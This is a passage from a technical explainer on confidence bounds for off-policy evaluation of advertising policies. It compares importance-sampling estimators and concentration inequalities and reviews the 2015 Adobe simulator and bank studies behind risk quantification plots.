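The conference paper's curves use ordinary importance-weighted returns, which vary more than necessary. A click on the first visit cannot depend on which advertisement the user sees on the second, yet the second advertisement still changes that click's weight. *Per-decision importance sampling*, which Doina Precup introduced in 2000, weights each reward only by the probability ratios up to that point:

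X = Σₜ (reward at visit t) × (product of the ratios for visits 1 to t)

For example, a user who clicked on B at the first visit and ignored B at the second has an ordinary importance-weighted return of 9 and a per-decision return of 3. Per-decision weighting keeps the expected value at 0.35 clicks but reduces the variance across all users from 2.44 to 1.57 and the largest possible value from 18 to 12. With 10,000 users and no capping, this raises the 95% lower bound from 0.292 to 0.306.

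The CUT inequality requires nonnegative values, but per-decision values can be negative if some rewards are penalties. In the gridworld described earlier, they could in principle be as low as about −10⁵⁸. Thomas therefore subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting. After weighting, he adds back the total he subtracted. The weights average 1, so the subtraction and addition cancel in expectation and the estimate remains unbiased. Thomas calls the result *normalized per-decision importance sampling* (NPDIS) and uses it for the curve in the risk quantification plot.

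In advertising, the lowest reward is already 0, so normalizing loses nothing. In the gridworld, it lost most of the benefit of per-decision weighting. Among 500,000 trajectories, the largest ordinary importance-weighted return was about 68, the largest per-decision value was 1.6 and the largest NPDIS value was about 60. Much of the return in the gridworld comes from a reward at the end of the trajectory, when the per-decision weight is the same as the ordinary one. Even so, the mean squared error of NPDIS was on average 72% of that of ordinary importance sampling in this comparison.

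For the vertical line that marks the new policy's estimated return, Thomas uses a different estimator, with some bias but much less variance. It builds on *weighted importance sampling*, in which the analyst divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. The estimate is a weighted average of returns that users produced, so it cannot fall outside their range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from logged data, describes this estimator as biased but consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the log grows.

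Thomas's version makes this calculation separately for each visit and adds up the results:

Σₜ [ Σᵢ (reward of user i at visit t) × wᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ ]

where wᵢₜ is the product of user i's ratios up to visit t. Its name is *consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling* (CWPDIS). The word "consistent" distinguishes it from an earlier estimator of Precup's, which divides by the sum of the weights over all visits at once. Thomas shows that the earlier version gives the wrong answer even when the old and new policies are identical: with two visits per user, it settles on half the true return.

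In small logs, CWPDIS is biased towards the expected return of the old (behavior) policy. With only one trajectory, the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving the return that the user produced under the old policy. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's expected return. The line on the plot will therefore tend to be too far left if the new policy is better, which is a cautious error, and too far right if it is worse, which makes the new policy look closer to the old one than it is.

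The move can also take a very large number of trajectories. In the harder of the two gridworld comparisons described earlier, the old policy's expected return was about 0.90, against 0.97 for the new one. The CWPDIS estimate started near 0.90 and had moved little toward 0.97 after four million trajectories.

CWPDIS cannot be used to compute the curve, because the CUT inequality needs a separate value for each trajectory and CWPDIS gives only one number for the whole log. CWPDIS can also overestimate the new policy's return when the old policy never takes some action that the new one would. Suppose the old policy shows only B, on which every user clicks, and the new one would show A, on which nobody clicks, half the time and B otherwise. The CWPDIS estimate will be 1 click per visit however large the log becomes, while the new policy would earn half a click. The NPDIS average doesn't overstate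 the new policy's return in expectation, so the curve remains a valid set of lower bounds even where the CWPDIS line beside it is badly wrong.

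## How much does the curve depend on the bound chosen?

The choice of bound can change the confidence at the baseline from 46% to more than 99.9999% for the same log of 10,000 users on the website with two advertisements. The baseline is the old policy's 0.25 clicks per user, and the importance-weighted returns average 0.35. Thomas compared the bounds available in 2015, which differ in how much of the log's information they use and in the assumptions they need.

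### The bounds of 2015

The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality uses only the average m and the largest possible value b. For n values between 0 and b, the bound is

L(δ) = m − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This formula doesn't account for how much the values vary, so its margin has to be wide enough for values as spread out as the range allows. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality, from which Thomas derived CUT, also uses the sample variance. This lets the part of its margin that depends on b shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. CUT replaces b with the cap.

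The Anderson–Massart inequality uses every value in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of values above any given level differs from the true share by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For nonnegative values, the resulting formula reduces to the average of all the values after the largest εn are replaced with zero. With 10,000 users and 95% confidence, about 136 values are replaced. The bound does not depend on the largest possible value, but all the data must come from one behavior policy.

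These bounds are exact. The t-based bound is approximate because it assumes the average is normally distributed. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap draws n values from the log with replacement, averages them, and repeats this 2,000 times. It is also approximate, because it treats the spread of those averages as the spread that averages from real logs would have. Without corrections, the 95% bound would be about the 100th lowest average. BCa picks a somewhat different rank to correct for bias and skewness.

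The table applies each bound to a log whose values occur exactly as often as expected. The BCa bounds are approximations.

| Bound | Main requirement | 95% bound | 99.9% bound | Confidence at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | known maximum (18) | 0.130 | 0.015 | 46% |
| Anderson–Massart | one behavior policy | 0.205 | 0.152 | 55% |
| Empirical Bernstein | known maximum (18) | 0.292 | 0.257 | 99.96% |
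| CUT | cap (9) chosen from other data | 0.283 | 0.259 | 99.98% |
| Student's t | normally distributed average | 0.324 | 0.302 | over 99.9999% |
| BCa bootstrap | resampled averages vary as real ones do | 0.325 | 0.305 | too high for 2,000 resamples to measure |

An executive who saw only the Chernoff–Hoeffding curve would probably reject a policy that is 40% better than the current one.

### When the possible maximum is over a billion

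The ranking of the exact bounds depends on the data. Thomas and colleagues compared four of them on the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories described earlier, whose importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191.

| Bound | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| CUT | 0.154 |
| Anderson–Massart | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

With this many trajectories, the Chernoff–Hoeffding margin is about 0.4% of the range, and the range term of the empirical Bernstein margin is less than 0.01% of it. The range here is over a billion, so even 0.01% of it is more than 100,000, whereas both quantities would be acceptably small if the range were 18. Reducing the empirical Bernstein range term to 0.05 would take well over 100 billion trajectories.

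Anderson–Massart avoids this problem, but its bound is still far below the average because it sets the largest 429 or so returns to zero. Those returns account for less than half a percent of the log but about 70% of the average. CUT keeps them but limits their size.

In the dissertation's gridworld experiments, Chernoff–Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and a bound based on the median of several group averages never produced a lower bound above zero. CUT was the best exact method in almost every case. Anderson–Massart beat it only in some comparisons with few trajectories, when both bounds were too low to be of much use. With ordinary importance sampling, CUT also beat the Bing engineers' approximate method in every gridworld experiment. An analyst who doesn't know whether CUT or Anderson–Massart will do better can compute both, each with half the error rate, and report the higher bound.

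### Counting the errors

A high lower bound is useful only if it exceeds the true mean no more often than its confidence level allows. Thomas tested this on a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail, chosen to resemble importance-weighted returns. In each of 1,000,000 trials, a program drew a sample, computed 95% lower bounds and checked whether they exceeded 100. Sample sizes ran from 5 to 2,000.

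The two exact bounds, CUT and Anderson–Massart, made no errors. This implies a true error rate below about three in a million on these data, although a 95% bound is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. The t-based bound's error rate started well below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed above 5% but close to it for most sample sizes. When Theocharous and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 trials and at least 20 values per sample, they described BCa's error rate as staying around the correct level throughout.

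The t-based bound is cautious here because the data have a long upper tail. A lower bound is wrong when it is too high, which usually happens when the log contains more than its share of very large values. Those values raise the average, but they also increase the standard deviation, which widens the margin. Suppose a log of 1,000 users on the advertising site contains four extra users who saw B twice and clicked both times. They raise the average by 0.072 but also raise the 95% margin from 0.081 to about 0.100, so the bound rises by only about 0.053. In logs with too few large values, the margin is too narrow, but the average is low too, so the lower bound is usually still correct.

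BCa removes much of this caution by correcting for skewness, which leaves less margin for error in its other approximations. Resampled averages vary slightly too little. With five values, their standard deviation is typically about 11% below the usual estimate of the standard error. The program must also estimate the skewness from the same log, which may contain few of the values that cause it.

Thomas also ran 100 trials of each comparison in the gridworld, mountain-car and marketing simulations. The exact methods had error rates near zero in all three. The t-based bound and BCa, applied to normalized per-decision returns, had error rates of roughly 5%. This is fairly weak evidence, since a bound with a true error rate of 5% will usually make one to nine errors in 100 trials.

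BCa with the weighted estimator CWPDIS gave the highest bounds in these experiments, and Thomas recommends it when an approximate method is acceptable. But its bounds were badly wrong in two gridworld comparisons where the new policy was worse than the old one. With few trajectories, the CWPDIS estimate is close to the old policy's return, so BCa was in effect bounding that return instead of the new policy's. In one of the comparisons, the average 95% bound was above the new policy's true return of about 0.90, while the old policy's return was about 0.97.

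Thomas calls this "concerning" but not "damning", because a bound that stays below the old policy's return won't lead anyone to replace the old policy with a worse one. Counting only the errors in which the bound also exceeded the old policy's return brought the error rate back to a reasonable level. That is a fair defense of a yes-or-no rule with the old policy as the baseline. It doesn't justify relying on the plot, because a reader who wants to know how far below 0.97 the new policy might fall would be looking at the part of the curve that is wrong.

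### Confidence levels that nobody tested

These error counts concern 95% bounds. CUT is an exact bound, so its guarantee holds at every other level too, and its curve may be too low but needs no further testing. A curve from an approximate bound can be nearly right at 95% but quite wrong at 99.9%.

The importance-weighted returns in the advertising log have a skewness of about 7, against 1.4 for the gamma distribution. With 10,000 users, a standard correction for skewness and the size of the tails puts the t-based bound's true error rate at about 4.3% instead of 5%, and at about 0.05% instead of 0.1%, so the bound is cautious at both levels. If the long tail pointed downward, as it can with per-decision weighting when some rewards are penalties, the error rates would be about 5.8% and 0.2%. Testing only at 95% confidence would then understate the problem, because the 99.9% bound would fail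 twice as often as permitted.

The bootstrap is also noisy at very high confidence levels. Of 2,000 resampled averages, about 100 lie in the lowest 5%, but only about two lie in the lowest 0.1%. The 99.9% bound therefore depends on roughly the second or third lowest average, which changes each time the program runs. If the program uses the second lowest, the true share of resampled averages below that value could easily be anything from 0.02% to 0.24%. Beyond about 99.95%, there are no resamples left to use. Running 100,000 resamples fixes this simulation noise, but it doesn't make the resampled averages behave more like averages from new logs.

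Limited computing time can make the problem worse. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) used 2,000 resamples for two estimators but only 224 for a slower one. With 224 resamples, about 11 averages fall in the lowest 5%, enough for a rough 95% bound, but only about 0.22 on average fall in the lowest 0.1%.

Thomas notes that medical researchers often use BCa and suggests that the method may be reliable enough even for high-risk applications. Its record in medicine somewhat supports using it for a 95% bound, but gives much less support for using it at the highest confidence levels in a risk quantification plot.

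### Betting against a low return

Since 2015, statisticians have found exact bounds that give up much less to caution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is higher than some candidate value m. After each observation X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

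where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing X. If the true mean is m or less, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst therefore rules out every m against which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ. The lower bound is the smallest m that remains.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that the values lie between 0 and 1 and that each has the same mean given the earlier ones. A lower bound needs weaker assumptions, because the wealth can't become negative as long as the values are nonnegative and λ is at most 1/m, however large an observation is. The method can therefore handle trajectories with many decisions and doesn't need a known maximum.

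For the advertising log, the best fixed stake at each confidence level gives bounds of 0.314 at 95% and 0.297 at 99.9%. Both bounds are exact and only slightly below the t-based ones. In practice, an analyst would get somewhat lower bounds, because they would have to choose the stakes without knowing which are best.

In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, betting intervals tended to be narrower than Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Anderson intervals, especially for lopsided data with low variance. A method by Phan and colleagues did extremely well on some of the same data, but it took over 11 minutes for 300 values, while betting took less than half a second. The simulations used values between 0 and 1, such as uniform and yes-or-no data, which are much easier to handle than importance-weighted returns.

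Betting suits a whole curve well because, if the analyst uses the same stakes for every confidence level, the curve's height at m is 1 − 1/wealth, or zero if the gambler has not made money. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's appendix has a graph of 1/wealth against m, which is close to a risk quantification plot turned upside down. However, their recommended stakes depend on the confidence level, so an analyst must either recompute them for each point or accept looser bounds at some levels. The endpoints also have no formula, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, so the analyst has to find them numerically.

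Logarithmic smoothing is a closely related method that does have a formula. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) develops it for problems with one decision at a time. Instead of capping a large weighted return X, the analyst replaces it with ln(1 + λX)/λ, which is close to X for small values and grows very slowly for large ones. For independent, nonnegative returns and a λ fixed in advance, the simplest lower bound of this kind is

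L(δ) = (1/n) × Σ ln(1 + λXᵢ)/λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

If μ is the policy's expected return, the product of all the terms 1 + λXᵢ has an expected value of at most exp(λnμ), so the chance that it exceeds exp(λnμ)/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. This proof works for trajectories with any number of decisions.

With the best λ for each level, the lower bound from the advertising log is 0.313 at 95% and 0.295 at 99.9%, almost the same as the betting bound. The curve is very easy to draw because, for a fixed λ, only the last term changes with δ. The λ that is best at 95% gives 0.290 at 99.9%, so using one value throughout lowers the bound only slightly. Rawat notes that the 2024 bounds also remain valid for choosing among policies.

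### Bounds built on weighted averages

None of the exact bounds above works with weighted importance sampling, but *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) proves an exact lower bound that does. Because the analyst knows the old policy, a program can redraw its actions many times to measure how much the weights would vary.

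The conditions allow only one decision per situation and require that exactly one action earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. An advertising log would violate the reward condition, since many users click on nothing. The paper leaves the extension to sequences of decisions for future work. The theorem also covers only confidence levels of about 73% and above. An analyst could repeat the 73% bound at lower levels, which would give the curve a vertical drop at its lower end.

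Within that range, Kuzborskij and colleagues tested many values of the error rate δ. They generated 10,000 simulated records under an old policy that differed moderately from the new one, which made the log about as informative as 655 records from the new policy. They repeated the experiment 100 times at each δ. Their bound never exceeded the true value. When δ was 10% or less, it was considerably higher than three exact alternatives but still well below the true value. On two of their eight real data sets, every confidence bound they tried was useless at 99%, so they reported results at 95%.

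An approximate method called empirical likelihood finds the lowest expected return that is still reasonably compatible with the data. In tests, its bounds were very close to the true value on average. But at small values of δ they failed more often than permitted, so a curve drawn from them would have looked best at the high confidence levels where it was least reliable.

Even an exact bound may not hold if its proof contains an error. Kuzborskij and colleagues note that an earlier version of their paper had a mistake in its treatment of bias, which they have since corrected.

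### Changing the estimator

When importance weighting puts most of the weight on a handful of trajectories, a better inequality can't make up for the lost information. Radi and colleagues trained new policies for the mountain car task and used 95% bootstrap bounds to decide when one was ready to replace the old policy. With weighted importance sampling, the bounds never showed that a new policy was better, even when it was. The bounds did show this with two other estimators, one that simulated the new policy in a model learned from the data and a *doubly robust* one that combined such a model with weighting. In one set of runs, both showed improvement by the fourth of ten rounds of training.

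There is a theoretical reason to expect large gains from using more structure. According to Rawat, the smallest variance an estimator can achieve may grow polynomially with the number of decisions instead of exponentially, provided the recorded situation contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Importance weighting does not require this assumption, so an analyst who switches methods gets a higher curve by assuming more about the data.

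*PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways of computing confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* applies the bootstrap to models with a limited number of situations and actions. The intervals in both papers can in principle be computed at many confidence levels, but any bootstrap version needs enough resamples to cover the highest levels on the curve.

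Nearly all of these methods also require the new policy to stay fixed. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) compares four popular interval methods and finds that two allow the old policy to change during data collection, but none allows the new policy to keep learning after deployment. If the new policy does keep learning, switching from one of these bounds to another would change the curve without making it valid.

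## What did the published plots show?

Some of the 2015 plots used simulators, so the researchers could run the new policy afterwards and find out how good it really was. The rest used records of real visitors to two banks' websites, where the new policy's true performance was unknown.

### The first simulator

Thomas and colleagues drew the three curves in their conference paper using the 20-visit advertising simulator described earlier. The simulator's data came from a Fortune 50 company's website with several hundred thousand visitors a day. In runs of a million simulated users each, the current policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one, which an in-house reinforcement-learning program had proposed, averaged about 0.086, or 12% more.

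The current policy was a weak baseline. Its 0.0765 clicks per user amount to a click rate of about 0.38% per visit, the same rate the paper gives for choosing between the two classes of advertisement by coin toss.

The first curve used 2 million users of the current policy. Its 95% bound was above 0.0765, but by so little that the authors doubted whether the improvement would repay the cost of a deployment. They added 3 million more users of the current policy and drew a second curve. Then they deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million users and drew a third curve from all 6 million. (Each new look at a growing log is another chance of error, which a 95% bound does not allow for.)

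| Users in the log | 95% bound | Gain over current policy at the bound | Shortfall from the true 0.086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million, current policy | 0.077 | 0.7% | 0.0090 |
| 5 million, current policy | 0.0803 | 5% | 0.0057 |
| 5 million, current policy, and 1 million, new policy | about 0.081 | about 6% | about 0.005 |

The paper prints the third bound as 0.81. That is more than nine times the new policy's true return, so it must be a misprint for about 0.081. A rough calculation supports this reading. Trajectories from the new policy have a weight of 1, so their returns vary little compared with the reweighted ones. When such trajectories make up a sixth of the log, the shortfall drops by about a sixth, from 0.0057 to 0.0048, which gives a bound of 0.0813.

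The first two bounds suggest that adding old data raises the bound slowly. The log grew by a factor of 2.5, and the shortfall shrank by a factor of 1.58, the square root of 2.5. At that rate, reaching a bound of 0.085 would take about 160 million users, or some 18 months of traffic at 300,000 visitors a day. The million users who saw the new policy would give about the same bound on their own, if their clicks vary roughly as independent clicks would. The third curve is lower because it was computed with one cap for the whole log, which gives all 6 million trajectories equal weight, including the 5 million noisy ones.

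The paper also plots the 95% bound, averaged over ten trials, against the size of the log, up to 20 million users. CUT gave much higher bounds than the older inequalities, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound never rose above −22 clicks per user. The largest standard deviation among the trials was 0.002, four times the 0.0005 by which the first curve's 95% bound exceeded the current policy's performance. Unless the bounds varied much less at 2 million users, another log of that size could easily have given a bound below the baseline.

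### The second simulator

The only plot Thomas published under the name "risk quantification plot" comes from a different company, one in the Fortune 20. Its simulator represented each user with ten numbers and gave each user ten visits, because few real users visited more than ten times. Thomas reported clicks per visit, which in this simulator is the number of clicks per user divided by ten.

The log contained data from 100,000 users, which Thomas considered a realistic amount for this client. The current policy served 90% of them, and a policy that chose between the two classes of advertisement with equal probability served the other 10%. Companies often reserve some traffic for random choices because it makes their logs easier to analyze. For users in the random group, each visit can multiply the importance weight by at most 2, so the weight after ten visits is at most 1,024.

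This practice has a price. The random policy earned only 0.0027 clicks per visit, against 0.00432 for the current one, so giving it a tenth of the users lowers the site's click rate by nearly 4%. That is slightly more than the improvement the plot could guarantee at 95% confidence:

| Marking on the plot | Clicks per visit | Compared with current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.00432 | |
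| 95% lower bound for the new policy | 0.00447 | 3% higher |
| CWPDIS estimate for the new policy | 0.00484 | 12% higher |
| True rate of the new policy | 0.004957 | 15% higher |

The true rate comes from running the new policy on 2 million simulated users. Thomas printed the plot both with and without this line.

The accompanying text contains two errors. It once gives the new policy's click rate as about 0.00447, which is the lower bound. It also calls the estimate of 0.00484 an 8% improvement, which understates the estimated gain by a third. The estimate is 8% above the lower bound but 12% above the current policy's rate.

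Thomas attributes the low estimate to the bias of CWPDIS towards the old policy's return. That bias would lower the estimate, but one log isn't enough to establish the cause. The estimate is 0.00012 below the true rate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even if all 100,000 users had seen the new policy, their observed click rate would have had a standard error of about 0.00007, and reweighting old data adds more variation.

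The guaranteed gain in this plot was larger than in the first curve from the earlier simulator (3% against 0.7%), with a twentieth as many users. The trajectories were half as long, which keeps the importance weights smaller, and the companies and policies were different. Per-decision weighting probably contributed little, since CUT did almost as well with ordinary weighting when Thomas compared 95% bounds in other experiments with this simulator.

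Thomas calls the plot "exceptionally compelling evidence" for deploying the new policy. That seems fair as a claim that the new policy beats the current one, given the simulator. But the argument for the plot was that one bound is not enough, and the printed graph supports that argument poorly. Its vertical axis is labeled only at 0, 0.95 and 1, so a reader can see that the curve extends above 95% but can't accurately read the 99% or 99.9% bound, and the text gives neither.

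### Two banks and two ways of counting clicks

*Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a month of records from one bank's website, covering about 200,000 visits. The bank had seven offers to choose from. The longer paper that introduced the name "risk plots" added a second bank, with twelve offers and 4 million visits. Both banks assigned each user to either a targeting strategy or random offers on the first visit and kept them there for the rest of the campaign. The random group supplied about 20,000 visits at the first bank and 250,000 at the second.

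The researchers trained new policies on the targeted visits and evaluated them on the random ones. The *greedy* policy predicted how likely the user was to click on each offer now, and usually showed the offer with the highest prediction. The *long-term* policy started with those predictions and revised them in rounds, each time setting an offer's value to the immediate click plus 0.9 times the best value it predicted for the user's next visit. Another round doesn't always improve the policy, so the program computed a lower bound after each one, on part of the random data, and kept the policy with the highest bound. The risk plots used a part of the random data that had played no role in that choice.

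Each policy can be judged by clicks per visit or by clicks per visitor. Theocharous and colleagues explain the difference with a carmaker's website. Showing a discount immediately may get a click from a user who never returns. Showing a finance offer first, then a service deal and then the discount may get fewer clicks per visit but more from each person. In their illustration, the first approach gets 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor. The second gets 6 clicks from 17 visits by 4 people, which is 0.35 per visit but 1.5 per visitor.

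In the plots for the first bank, the greedy policy did best on clicks per visit and the long-term policy did best on clicks per visitor. The paper reports the same result for the second bank but does not include those graphs.

This is what one would hope to see, but the evidence for the reversal is thin. Only about 5% of visits were return visits, and the reversal must come from those. First visits favor the same policy in both calculations because their importance weights are the same, at least under the per-decision weighting that the authors mostly used. If half of the first bank's random visits went into the final test, about 500 of them were return visits. The plots for this bank cover returns of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so those 500 visits would have produced about 25 clicks.

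The overall estimates were noisy too. The random group saw seven offers equally often, so if a policy picks its top-ranked offer 90% of the time, each visit where the user saw that offer gets a weight of 6.3. On 10,000 test visits, the estimated click rate would have a standard error of about 0.005, a quarter of the range on the graph. The two policies shared the same test users and probably often agreed, so the difference between them was less noisy than that. The lower-bound curves don't show how much less, because each curve describes only one policy. The second bank's results agreed, which is some further evidence because its log was more than ten times as large, although clicks there were several times rarer.

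The bank plots also leave out the performance of the targeting strategy that the banks were already using for most of their visitors, which is the comparison a bank would most want. They compare the greedy and long-term policies with the random one instead. Beating random offers was not easy, since the first paper reports no gain over them until the researchers discarded most of the information about each user. But a policy can beat random offers and still be worse than the one it would replace. The graphs are incomplete by the dissertation's later definition, which requires the current policy's performance.

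### Three bounds and some added randomness

On the second bank's data, the BCa bootstrap curve was the highest, followed by the t-based curve and then the CUT curve, the same order as in the simulated experiments. In the first paper, Theocharous and colleagues remark that the approximate bounds seemed to rank the policies clearly, and they expected CUT to improve with more data. However, the bank data can't show whether the higher curves were correct.

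The last bank experiment varied the randomness of the new policy. The policy showed its top-ranked offer with probability 1 − ε and split the remaining ε equally among the other offers. The researchers usually set ε to 0.1, but for the second bank they also drew a CUT curve with ε at 0.5.

The larger ε makes the policy easier to evaluate. With twelve offers, a visit on which the user saw the favorite has a weight of 10.8 when ε is 0.1 and 6 when it is 0.5. For a user who saw the favorite on two visits, the weights are about 117 and 36. The estimate therefore depends less on a few users and is more precise. But a policy with ε at 0.5 shows an offer other than its favorite half the time, so it is a worse policy, with an expected return closer to that of random offers. Theocharous and colleagues advise using the same ε when comparing two policies for this reason.

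The same reasoning applies to deployment. A curve computed with ε at 0.1 describes a policy that shows something other than its top-ranked option on one visit in ten. If the bank then switches off the randomness, it deploys a different policy, which may well be better but has no lower bound of its own. The paper presents randomness as a requirement of its method, but strictly only the old policy has to be random. The bank could have evaluated a policy with ε at 0 from the same data, though the weights would have been somewhat larger.

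### What the simulators and the bank data could test

In the simulators, every 95% bound on the plots was below the true return. This is reassuring but weak evidence about error rates, because a method that was wrong 30% of the time would still give a bound below the true return on seven logs out of ten. The three bounds in the conference paper are also not independent checks, because each log contains the one before it.

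A proper test of a whole curve would take many logs. The researcher would record the curve's height at the true return for each log, then check that the height exceeded 90% on at most a tenth of the logs, and do the same for other levels. With a simulator, this takes only computing time. None of the 2015 publications reports such a test, and the error counts by Thomas described earlier covered only 95% bounds. The lack of a test matters mainly for the bank plots drawn with approximate bounds.

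The simulators were also designed to satisfy that proof's assumptions. Their users were independent of one another and responded to a given advertisement in the same way before and after deployment. Thomas acknowledges that the model leaves out some difficulties of real traffic, where many users are active at once and nobody can tell when a trajectory is over, since a user may return after any length of time. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017), much the same group called the assumption of unchanging behavior "typically false" in digital marketing.

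The "true" return in a simulator is the return with simulated users, which Adobe's software generated by learning from data to imitate real ones, and not the return on the company's website. Theocharous and colleagues describe accurate simulators for advertising as "notoriously hard to learn" and give this as a reason for evaluating policies directly from logs. So the simulator plots are good evidence that the calculation gives useful bounds when its assumptions hold, and the bank plots show that the calculation can be done on an ordinary company's records. To get evidence that the bounds hold on a real website, someone would have to deploy one of the policies and compare its results with the curve. None of these publications reports doing so.

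The examples are also limited, because both simulator plots show a new policy that was truly better than the current one, by 12% and 15%. No published plot shows a policy that looked promising but was in fact worse, which is the case where a company most needs the plot to work.

### Use at Adobe

In September 2015, Thomas wrote that Adobe's researchers were still using risk quantification plots to evaluate new policies and were working to pass the technology to the team behind Test and Target, Adobe's product for personalizing websites. This is the clearest statement that anyone was using the plots outside a published experiment, but it comes from their inventor and describes use by researchers, not customers.

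Adobe filed one of its patent applications in November 2014, before any of the papers appeared. This shows commercial interest, but companies often patent things they never sell.

Part of the research seems to have reached the product. Adobe (2015) mentioned a customer-lifetime value algorithm in Target in an October blog post, and Adobe (2016) announced a "new lifetime value (LTV) algorithm" the following March. According to the announcement, the algorithm accounts for all of a customer's possible future interactions and works best on sites with many returning visitors. This closely resembles the aim of the bank studies. Taft (2016), in *Adobe Target Gains New Mobile, Data Science Capabilities*, reported the launch and quoted several Adobe managers on what the algorithm does for marketers, but did not mention lower bounds, confidence levels or plots. Adobe may have used them internally to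 test the algorithm, but there seems to be no public record of this.

Adobe's undated product documentation points to a simpler method for everyday use. Adobe's *Automated Personalization (AP)* names random forest as the feature's main algorithm, and Adobe says the same of a related feature called Auto-Target. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The bank studies used random forests to predict immediate clicks for the greedy policy, though they also used them inside the long-term policy.

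Five years after the first plots, Theocharous and colleagues reviewed Adobe's research on recommendation systems designed for more than the next click. They wrote that Adobe Research had been implementing such systems, including one for advertisements, but that they were still "in their infancy in the industry". The review describes the risk plots again with the two banks' data from 2015 and adds no new cases.

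Other researchers have adopted the bounds more readily than the plot. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), for example, credits the 2015 work for its method of bounding a policy's performance from logged data. Its algorithm, SEA, computes lower and upper bounds at a chosen confidence level and uses them to deploy new models automatically, without a plot.

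## How should the plot be read when deciding whether to deploy?

A company can read the curve up from the baseline return to find the confidence that the new policy performs at least as well, or across from a required confidence level to find the lower bound on the policy's return. Both readings give the same yes-or-no answer, because a 95% lower bound that reaches the baseline means at least 95% confidence that the policy matches or beats it. It is still worth doing both, since the first shows how narrowly the policy passed or failed, and the second shows how much improvement the company can count on at the required confidence level.

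### Where to put the baseline

The current policy's return is the right baseline only if switching is free. Otherwise, the company should add the cost of switching to that return, expressed in the same units. Suppose returns are measured in clicks per user and the current policy averages 0.49. Switching costs $30,000, a click is worth $2, and the company expects to serve a million users before it next replaces the policy. The cost is three cents per user, or 0.015 clicks, which raises the baseline to 0.505.

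For policies A and B, whose 95% bounds are both 0.50, this small change reverses the order.

| Baseline | Confidence for A | Confidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.500 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.505 | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| 0.550 | 79% | 0.7% |

B's curve is so steep that the switching cost takes away ten percentage points of confidence, while A loses less than three.

The policy with the higher confidence of beating the baseline isn't necessarily the better choice. At a baseline of 0.49, that policy is B, but its estimated gain is 0.03 clicks per user, compared with 0.11 for A. Thomas treats the required confidence as a minimum and, among the policies that meet it, prefers the one with the highest predicted return. By that rule, a company that requires 95% confidence would choose A, but one that requires 99% would choose B, because A's 99% lower bound is only 0.459, which is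 below the baseline. With the switching cost included, neither policy meets a 95% requirement, and only A meets a 90% requirement.

### Scarce data or a bad policy?

A lower bound below the baseline can mean that the policy is bad or that the log contains too little information about it. A and B have the same 95% lower bound, which is below the baseline of 0.55. An *upper bound* can help distinguish the two cases. It is a number that the expected return should not exceed, with the same kind of guarantee over repeated logs. The 95% upper bound is 0.70 for A and 0.54 for B, so there is good evidence that B falls short of the baseline, but A could still be above or below it.

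A t-based curve already contains these upper bounds, since the 95% upper bound is the return at which the curve's height is 5%. B's height of 0.7% at 0.55 is therefore evidence that B's true return is below 0.55. On a CUT curve, a low height may only reflect how conservative the method is, so an analyst using CUT has to calculate upper bounds separately.

To find an upper bound on the new policy's expected return, Thomas recommends reversing the returns before importance weighting them. For the website with two advertisements, the analyst would count each user's visits without a click, weight those counts, and compute a lower bound on their average. Each user makes two visits, so the expected number of clicks can be at most 2 minus that bound. The weighted counts have a long upper tail, which CUT can cap. The analyst could instead weight the returns first, subtract each weighted return from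 the largest possible one, find a lower bound on the average difference, and subtract that bound from the largest possible value. This works for the website, where the largest possible value is 18, but fails when that value is over a billion.

The reversal makes the upper bound looser, because most visits end without a click and so the weighted counts vary more than the weighted clicks. For 10,000 users and a new policy whose true value is 0.35, the obvious method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.408 and the reversed method gives 0.464.

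With only 1,000 users, the 95% lower bound was 0.133, far below the old policy's 0.25, and a company might have rejected the new policy on that basis. The upper bound from the same log, by the obvious method, is 0.639. A range from 0.133 to 0.639 says very little about whether the new policy beats 0.25, so the log is too small to decide. (If each bound is correct for at least 95% of logs, both are correct together for at least 90%.)

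### Deploying, waiting, trying and rejecting

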